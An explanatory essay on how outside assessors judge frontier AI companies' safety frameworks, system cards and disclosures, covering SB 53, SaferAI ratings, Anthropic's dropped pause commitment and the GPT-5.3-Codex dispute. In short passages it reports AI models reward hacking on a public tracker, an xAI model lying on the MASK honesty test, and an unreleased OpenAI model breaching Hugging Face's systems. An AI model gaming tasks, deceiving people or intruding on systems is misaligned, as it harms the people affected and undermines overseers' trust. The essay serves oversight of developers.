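# How Outsiders Assess the Safety Conduct of Frontier AI Companies

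## What outsiders can and cannot observe

Outside assessors try to establish whether frontier AI companies manage the severe risks of their technology the way they say they do. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, model theft, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. The companies publish a good deal about how they handle such risks, but most of the work happens on private servers and in private meetings. Assessors have to infer it from documents, people who were there, and the behavior of released products.

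### The companies and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability level of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Definitions differ on where to draw the line. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, arguing that capabilities bear more directly on risk than computing power or spending does. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), uses computing power instead. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

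A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds trigger action, and what action it takes. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to publish the scope of its testing, the results, and its reasons for deciding to deploy. OpenAI also reserves the right to redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

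A system card, which Google calls a "model card", is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report by the time a model reaches customers, and they can use the system card to meet this requirement. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because the law requires only summaries, readers get the developer's account of the tests rather than the test records.

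Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. Staff may use such a model to write code or run experiments, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) list ways a released model becomes visible regardless of what its developer discloses. Users report problems, researchers analyse the model, the press covers it, and competitors examine it. A model used only internally produces none of these signals. SB 53 does little to fill this gap for the public, because it requires public reports only when a third party gets the model. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they see in internal use, but those summaries are confidential. According to a California State Assembly analysis,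 legislators dropped these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

Research compute is the processing capacity a company uses for experiments and training AI models, as opposed to serving customers. How the company divides it between making models safer and making them more capable would be a good indication of its priorities, but outsiders rarely see the division. Compute is among the subjects on which companies disclose least, according to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic scoring of what developers publish. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the index's average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. The researchers changed their criteria between editions, which may explain some of the fall.

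### Commitment, policy, practice and outcome

Someone who judges a company's safety conduct may be judging its commitments, written policies, practices, or outcomes. A commitment is a promise to outsiders, like those that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit on AI safety in 2024. A written policy is a set of rules a company gives itself, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. A practice is what staff and machines actually do. An outcome is the result of that practice, including whether the safeguards hold and whether anyone gets hurt.

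Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 shows that evidence about one part of a company's safety conduct may reveal little about another. At the Seoul summit, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a model card, so the promise had not been reliable evidence that Google would publish one. The missing card was also poor evidence of whether Google had tested the model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that the model had been tested before release, and outsiders had only that statement as evidence.

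The dispute continued after the card came out. By August, according to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers were calling the delay a breach of trust and complaining that the card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, while the company maintained that it was fulfilling its commitments. None of this shows whether the model was dangerous, since a model can be harmful or harmless regardless of how well it was tested.

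Organisational researchers call the gap between policy and practice "decoupling". *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reviews research on it in light of growing pressure on organisations to bring the two into line. Researchers also use the term "means-ends decoupling" for cases where an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the results still fall far short of what it expected. A company's practice can also be more careful than its policy. The company may take a precaution but not write it down, so that it stays free to stop, and an assessor who reads only policies would miss it.

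### The kinds of evidence

What an assessor can learn about each of the four depends a great deal on who decided what went into the evidence.

| Evidence | Who chose its content | What it can show | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports (system cards, blog posts, survey answers, legal filings) | The company | Commitments; the company's account of its practices; test results that nobody else holds | Favourable selection; summaries in place of records; silence about failures |
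| Framework text | The company | The written policy, and how it changes between versions | Loose wording that leaves room for discretion; no sign of whether anyone follows it |
| Employee testimony | The employee, within the limits of memory and confidentiality agreements | Practices, internal disputes, pressure on staff | People with grievances or strong convictions come forward more readily; each saw only part of the company |
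| Leaks and journalism | The leaker, then the reporter and editor | Practices the company did not disclose; internal documents | A tilt towards conflict and failure; anonymous sources; missing context |
| Court records | The opposing parties, under a judge's orders | Internal documents and sworn statements that the company would not have volunteered | Limited to the dispute; each side picks what helps it; often old, with parts under seal |
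| Inside access | The assessor and the company, by negotiation | Practices at first hand; sometimes the records behind a self-report | The company can narrow the scope; the assessor may want to be invited back |

A self-report is any statement about a company's conduct whose content the company itself chose. Some rows of the table therefore mix self-reports with other evidence. A court file, for example, can contain both the company's own pleading, which is a self-report, and an email that the other side obtained by court order, which is not. The company also chooses the text of its framework, but that text has a separate row because it is authoritative on what the policy is, and anyone can quote it and compare versions. It is weak evidence of anything else about the company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, has experts grade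 nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index describes Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, as reasonable in quality but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

Inside access, listed last in the table, is the most direct, but developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They usually grant it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues describe. Most evaluators have only the access of an ordinary user. A few have had much more, the most extensive being that of an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works within a developer for weeks or months with access to non-public material.

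Outsiders can also test released products, which the table omits because it requires no insider or document. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results are fairly hard evidence about outcomes, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether the developer knew of the behaviour before release, whether its framework called for a response, or how its unreleased models behave.

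### Who assesses, and who relies on the result

Several kinds of outsiders assess AI companies' safety conduct, and their roles overlap. Rating groups, such as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, a nonprofit that ranks safety frameworks, compare companies with one another. Academic researchers score particular promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Journalists uncover what companies have not volunteered, and the Future of Life Institute credits them with surfacing practices that its other sources would have missed. Regulators receive confidential filings. Evaluators, including the nonprofit METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, test the models, sometimes before release.

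Most people who need to assess a frontier AI company's safety conduct cannot do so themselves. Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers. A hospital or ministry choosing a model has to decide whether to trust the developer's safeguards, and legislators have to decide whether voluntary promises are enough. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, partly because they lack the data to price them. Brundage and colleagues conclude that public information is not enough for these decisions and that independent auditors with deep access should provide the rest. Some of them work for organisations that already do such assessments, including METR, so they have a stake in this recommendation, but groups that work entirely from public material report the same problem.

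### Silence, and the weight of evidence

The central difficulty for outsiders is that companies control what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute says this makes it hard to distinguish between "poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". The Institute also cannot verify individual claims itself, so it must assume that official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

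The security of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, is hard for outsiders to assess. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. Wang and colleagues gave 16 companies an average score of 17% on the White House commitment to protect weights, compared with 53% across all the commitments. They gave 11 of the companies a zero, which meant only that they did not find sufficient evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company with excellent security might have good reason not to describe it.

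The Future of Life Institute also lacked information on investment in weight security, so it left that item out of its index and looked at how companies assess cyber risks instead. Neither this nor counting silence as failure shows how much a company invests. Counting silence as failure penalizes companies that protect their weights but keep the details private, while leaving the item out spares negligent ones. Wang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the promises were public and that companies could probably disclose more without harming themselves. That seems a fair reason to score disclosure, but a much weaker reason to treat the score as a measure of security.

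The law now gives a little support to the assumption of truthfulness. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. That is a modest deterrent for a company with revenues above $500 million. Kwon and Casper write that the law creates no independent mechanism for checking what companies submit about their internal systems.

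Since nearly all the evidence is imperfect, an assessor needs some way of saying how much each piece should count. The likelihood ratio does this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

To update a belief, multiply the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

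Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a developer ran a certain biological-risk test before releasing a model, and starts at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. An outside evaluator then publishes a note saying that its staff took part in the test. The assessor estimates that such a note would appear 40% of the time if the developer had run the test, and 5% of the time if it had not, since the evaluator might have confused it with a different test. The note is therefore 8 times as likely if the test was run, and multiplying the starting odds by 8 gives 2 to 1, or 67%. The inputs here are invented, and in real cases they are rough judgements, but writing them down lets a critic say which one is wrong.

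With the same figures, the ratio when no note appears is 60 ÷ 95, or about 0.63. The probability that a test was run then falls only from 20% to about 14%, because evaluators would usually be silent either way. If a disclosure rule meant that a note followed 95% of the tests developers ran, the ratio for silence would be 5 ÷ 95. The probability would then fall to a little over 1%, so a duty to disclose is useful to an assessor even when a company publishes nothing.

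The same arithmetic applies to a company's own statements. If a developer would claim to have run the test in 95% of cases where it had and 80% of cases where it had not, the ratio is about 1.2, and the claim raises the assessor's confidence that the test was run from 20% to 23%. An assessor who assumes that official reports are truthful replaces the 80% with zero, so the company's claim makes them certain, however doubtful they were before.

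## Turning safety frameworks into claims that can be checked

The likelihood ratio applies only to claims that are either true or false. Safety frameworks contain some such claims, mixed with aims, explanations and statements of intent, so an assessor has to extract them before weighing any evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published frameworks. Together the frameworks run to more than 100 pages, few enough for one person to read closely.

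### Splitting a clause into parts

The assessor breaks each promise in a framework into the actor, the action, the trigger, the deadline and any exceptions. The assessor also notes what an outsider would see if the company broke the promise, and records the framework's version number and effective date because the company can change the wording at any time. The same method works on promises made outside frameworks, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute for safety research, or the September 2026 pledges of employee-like access for outside evaluators.

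Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is useful to practise on because it is long and fairly specific. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In one clause, Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis "within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" with risks well beyond those of any model it has already analysed in public. The clause covers sabotage by an AI system with goals of its own and the automation of AI research.

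| Part | What the clause contains | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic; no named person makes the determination | Only the company as a whole |
| Action | Publish an analysis of the model's risks | Whether an analysis appears |
| Trigger | Anthropic determines that the risks "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed | Nothing, unless Anthropic announces it or someone leaks it |
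| Deadline | 30 days after the determination | Nothing, without the date of the determination |
| Exception | None here, but elsewhere Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer "judgment calls" on interpretation | Nothing, unless Anthropic publishes the officer's ruling |

If outsiders see no analysis, Anthropic may have broken this promise, but it may also have no such model or not yet have reached a determination about one. To show a breach, an assessor would need a dated internal document, an employee's account, or a later system card that revealed how long staff had been using the model.

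In the same policy, Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of its models' dangers and safeguards, every three to six months. On the assessor's list this becomes "Anthropic published each Risk Report within six months of the previous one", which anyone can check by comparing publication dates.

Other promises are nearly impossible to break. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The company can drop the safeguard and still comply if it reports the change. Outsiders would therefore need to check whether Anthropic made a noteworthy change without reporting it.

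### What makes a clause uncheckable

Many thresholds are purely qualitative. All twelve companies in SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Adding a number does not always make a threshold easier to check. Anthropic's models would cross its threshold for automated AI research if, for example, AI progress ran at twice the speed the company would expect without significant help from AI, and automation was a plausible cause. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without that help. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

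Undefined terms cause disputes even when the facts are public. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such disputes recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that it had run further safety evaluations. Most people would call that jump a material increase, but Google had never specified how large an increase must be to count as material.

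In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators concluded that the wording was unambiguous, but no independent body had the authority to settle the matter before release.

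An assessor needs information about several companies to check a clause that depends on what competitors do. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SaferAI warns that companies measuring their risk against one another's could all lower their standards.

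It also matters who decides. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. That power lets leaders reject the group's advice without breaking the framework. At Google DeepMind, the Institute could not establish which body can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Anthropic is clearer about who decides. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve it if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Naming the decision-makers gives a journalist or a court someone to question, although it does not ensure that the decision is sound.

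### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria in an assessment first published in December 2025. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. Each framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the company does not mention the subject, 25% means it covers the subject partially and in little detail, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A company that says it "may consider" a step scores lower than one that promises to take it. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed it for consistency.

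Overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing text on every criterion. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting the best text from its competitors.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Highest scorer |
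|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | Anthropic, 49% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | Anthropic, 41% |

Risk identification has the lowest median, partly because no company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. SaferAI nevertheless says the weakest area is risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurements should trigger action. Ten of the twelve companies scored below 22% on it, and the best existing provisions combined reach only 39%. In governance, good provisions exist but few companies have adopted them. For example, the median score for having an executive risk officer is zero.

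A later edition of the paper keeps these scores and adds that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the assessment period. Anthropic's 34% therefore applies to version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. SaferAI's earlier ratings, from 2024, also covered system cards and research papers, so comparing the two rounds would mix changes in method with changes in the companies.

### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

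Version 2.2 contained a commitment that Anthropic has since dropped. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had to stop if they were not ready. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

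Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In the July text, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as those it concludes have crossed its automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

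An outsider could almost never show that Anthropic had broken these promises. The triggers depend on what Anthropic believes about its own models and its competitors, and the company expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The old commitment also depended on Anthropic's judgement of its own models, but not on what anyone else was doing.

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a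 reason more relevant to outside assessment. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not believe it made unreasonable calls as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict pause clause can make the company's own test results less trustworthy.

Critics reply that commitments matter most when they become inconvenient. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic as replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. Gallagher notes that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies under commercial pressure. She also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53, so its detailed promises are voluntary and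 only vague ones are legally binding. OpenAI published its own legal compliance document in May 2026, although OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. An assessor therefore has to record which document is legally binding as well as which version is in force.

Anthropic may be right about what is safest for the world, but outsiders have still lost a promise that the company could break on its own. In exchange, they have gained promises about procedure, several of which they can check. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports on a schedule and disclose where it has redacted them. It must also commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but it does not promise to publish the result.

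The change also shows why an assessor needs the old text. Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.0 describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation elsewhere, but does not mention pausing. The policy page (Anthropic, 2026) has marked-up comparisons for the minor revisions of April and May but not for version 3.0. A reader has to compare versions 2.2 and 3.0 to see that the commitment was removed.

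Old versions of a policy can also preserve evidence of a breach. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. In the same update it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The reason is plausible and the delay was trivial, but someone who read only the new policy would think the company had finished well before the deadline.

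### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. That is a reason to compare the texts of the pledges directly. The evidence is better for some companies than for others.

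OpenAI's 2025 clause about competitors is specific and has a date, but the company has been revising the framework again since the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the document after one unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, showed signs of critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anyone judging how OpenAI handled Astra needs the framework as it stood at the time.

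The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, but also tells it to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". The case against Meta is weaker. The Institute includes Meta among the four companies, but the summary does not identify the clause that changed, and its recommendations to Meta concern thresholds, audits and whistleblowing. An assessor should check both versions of Meta's text before repeating the charge.

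Companies can also slow down when no clause requires it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. These actions count as kept promises only if someone can match them to a clause that was in force at the time.

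OpenAI now proposes common standards under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross a set capability threshold. It favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. A company could therefore set a precise numerical threshold that outsiders could not check.

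### Finding silent edits

Companies sometimes change their frameworks without announcing it. SaferAI noticed that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. Only someone with a copy of the draft could make this connection. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI removed a provision from its framework in April 2025 without listing the change. The wiki entry isn't proof, but anyone with both versions of the framework can compare them to check the claim.

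Several projects now watch for such edits. The Midas Project's Watchtower is the most relevant, since it tracks both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* automatically detects changes to the policies of 59 AI platforms and keeps past versions. It covers safety frameworks as well as privacy and usage policies. Open Terms Archive has recorded the policies of 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, but it concentrates on rules for using the products and may not include a given safety framework.

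Automated trackers detect changes in a framework's wording, but a person still has to work out whether those changes alter a promise. It is also sensible to save a copy of every framework on the day of reading and submit another to a public web archive, so that a company cannot dispute its wording at the time.

### Does grading text reward good drafting?

A company could do well on all of this through skilful drafting, without making any model safer. SaferAI acknowledges that its method may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. The method also cannot detect when a company has set a threshold too high to catch anything dangerous.

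Some of its results fit the objection. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Good advice may have improved the company's practices too, but the score doesn't measure that. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, which SaferAI attributes partly to Google's wording leaving more to the company's discretion. AI Lab Watch, which also rates conduct beyond the frameworks, instead gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

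A clearly written framework can still commit a company to little, however. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for its more sensible structure and clearer thinking, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

The better reply to the objection is that a written framework gives outsiders a standard to measure later conduct against. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week later. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can judge that excuse only because xAI had written down a numerical threshold.

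xAI could have avoided this embarrassment by giving no number, and a rating that penalises broken promises but ignores vague ones would have rewarded it for doing so. Assessors can avoid this problem by publishing one score for how checkable a company's promises are and another for whether it kept them.

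## Weighing what companies report about themselves

An assessor checking whether a company kept a promise usually starts with the company's own reports, because for many practices there is no other account. Bare assurances in these reports are weak evidence, but specific statements are stronger. If a developer publishes a score, a date and the name of an outside tester, the tester or an employee may be able to contradict a false claim, which makes lying riskier.

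### What the different reports contain

A system card covers one model at about the time of its release, and the better ones are long and technical. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the cyber tests in one developer's card. The developer used public benchmarks, 23 private hacking challenges made with the security firm Irregular, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers made with Carnegie Mellon University. The developer also listed the tools it gave the model.

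A risk report, such as Anthropic's, argues for an estimate of the overall risk from all of a company's models. It contains more reasoning than a system card, so a reader has to check each step of the argument as well as the facts.

Some assessors, such as the Future of Life Institute, choose survey questions and send them to developers, who answer in their own words. An assessor learns more from a precise question left blank than from a gap in a system card, because the company cannot simply have overlooked the subject.

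The law penalises false statements in companies' statutory filings to regulators, which gives the filings some extra weight, but the public sees only part of them.

### Reading a test result

For each result, a reader wants to know who tested the model, which version they tested and when, how hard they tried to draw out the capability, and what result would have changed the decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned questions like these into a reporting standard with 28 criteria. The standard applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but most of the criteria make sense for other tests too.

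It matters which version of a model a company tested, because developers keep training a model until shortly before release and can test it with or without its safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly on a biology test even when it is capable of answering every question. That low score is relevant to ordinary customers, but it is weak evidence of what someone could do after stealing the model and removing the refusals.

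The date of a test shows whether anyone had time to act on the results. STREAM asks developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment. If staff finished a test the night before a launch, it probably had little influence on the launch.

Readers also need to know who ran the test and on what terms. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the access they had to the model. "External testing" in a system card could therefore mean a month of work with full access or an afternoon with the public product. The best check is a separate report by the evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, has published some of its findings independently of the developers, including those on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

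Effort matters because a weak attempt can miss a capability that the model has. Testers call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". It includes giving the model suitable tools, good instructions and several attempts. In 2025, Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* argues that Anthropic had substantially under-elicited the model on at least one of the tests behind this claim.

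The likelihood ratio shows how much this can matter. Suppose a careless test misses a dangerous capability half the time and a thorough one misses it one time in ten, while both correctly clear 95% of models that lack it. A clean result is then 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks the capability when the test was careless, and 9.5 times as likely when it was thorough. Starting from even odds, the careless test raises a reader's confidence that the capability is absent to 66%, and the thorough one raises it to 90%. I.e. two system cards could print the same reassuring result and deserve very different amounts of trust. (The rates are invented.)

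Developers are worst at stating what result would have changed their decision. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold for high risk. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* notes that o3 scored near the ceiling on one of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain what further result would have put the model over the threshold, so readers could not tell whether the model had narrowly stayed below it or whether OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion whatever the results.

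### The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex is worth reading this way because a decision about safeguards depended on one of its conclusions. OpenAI said the disputed safeguards against misalignment were unnecessary because the model could not work independently over long periods. Readers need evidence to judge whether the model lacked that ability, however they interpret the framework's wording.

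Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI based its conclusion on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI used proxy evaluations, which test something related to the ability in question, because it had no definitive test of the ability itself.

Both grounds came from inside the company, and some outside evidence contradicted them. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to start with fairly high odds that the new model could work alone for long periods, so the proxies would have to be good to outweigh it. How good they were depends on how often they would miss a model that had the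 ability. In its statement to Fortune, OpenAI gave neither that rate nor a score that would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

OpenAI set out its narrower reading of the rule in the same card that reported the model was exempt. It may well have intended that reading all along, but outsiders could not know the standard before they saw the result, so they cannot rule out that the result influenced the standard.

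A coding model's autonomy also depends on the software around it, which can store notes, rerun failed steps and split up long jobs. A reader would therefore want to know what software OpenAI used in the proxy tests and whether customers could build something better.

An assessor can reasonably record that OpenAI put the model through its review process, because the company said so publicly and could face a penalty if the statement were false. The evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy is much weaker, and an assessor could fairly record that claim as "not established."

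### How well published tests support the conclusions

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts separately scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and all three authors then settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

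Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were at least partially satisfied by one or more of the reports, and eight of those were fully satisfied. The reports met fewer criteria on any individual test. The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude report's best result was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. None of the three companies satisfied the remaining seven criteria in the summary. None gave an example question from its tests, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which it would have abandoned its conclusion.

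Omissions like these can change what a result seems to mean. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (One comparison is rough, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.)

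A correct number can also mislead, as one did in OpenAI's o3 report. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several. Both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version probably could not measure improvement beyond the level o1 had already reached. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published, so OpenAI was not ignoring established practice, but it did not warn readers that its choice of format might hide progress.

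The study has limits. All three authors helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own view of what matters. They looked at one report per company, all written before STREAM existed, and left out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps human novices, which may be better evidence than benchmarks. STREAM also scores how well a test is documented, so a poor test can score well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for displaying published results, calls this danger "safetywashing", meaning that developers may present high completeness scores as proof that their evaluations are good.

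Others criticize the companies' reasoning. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* looks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and argues that they usually report strong results, especially on biology and cyber tests, without explaining why those results indicate safety. Better documentation would not fix that, because a company could satisfy every criterion about test construction and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

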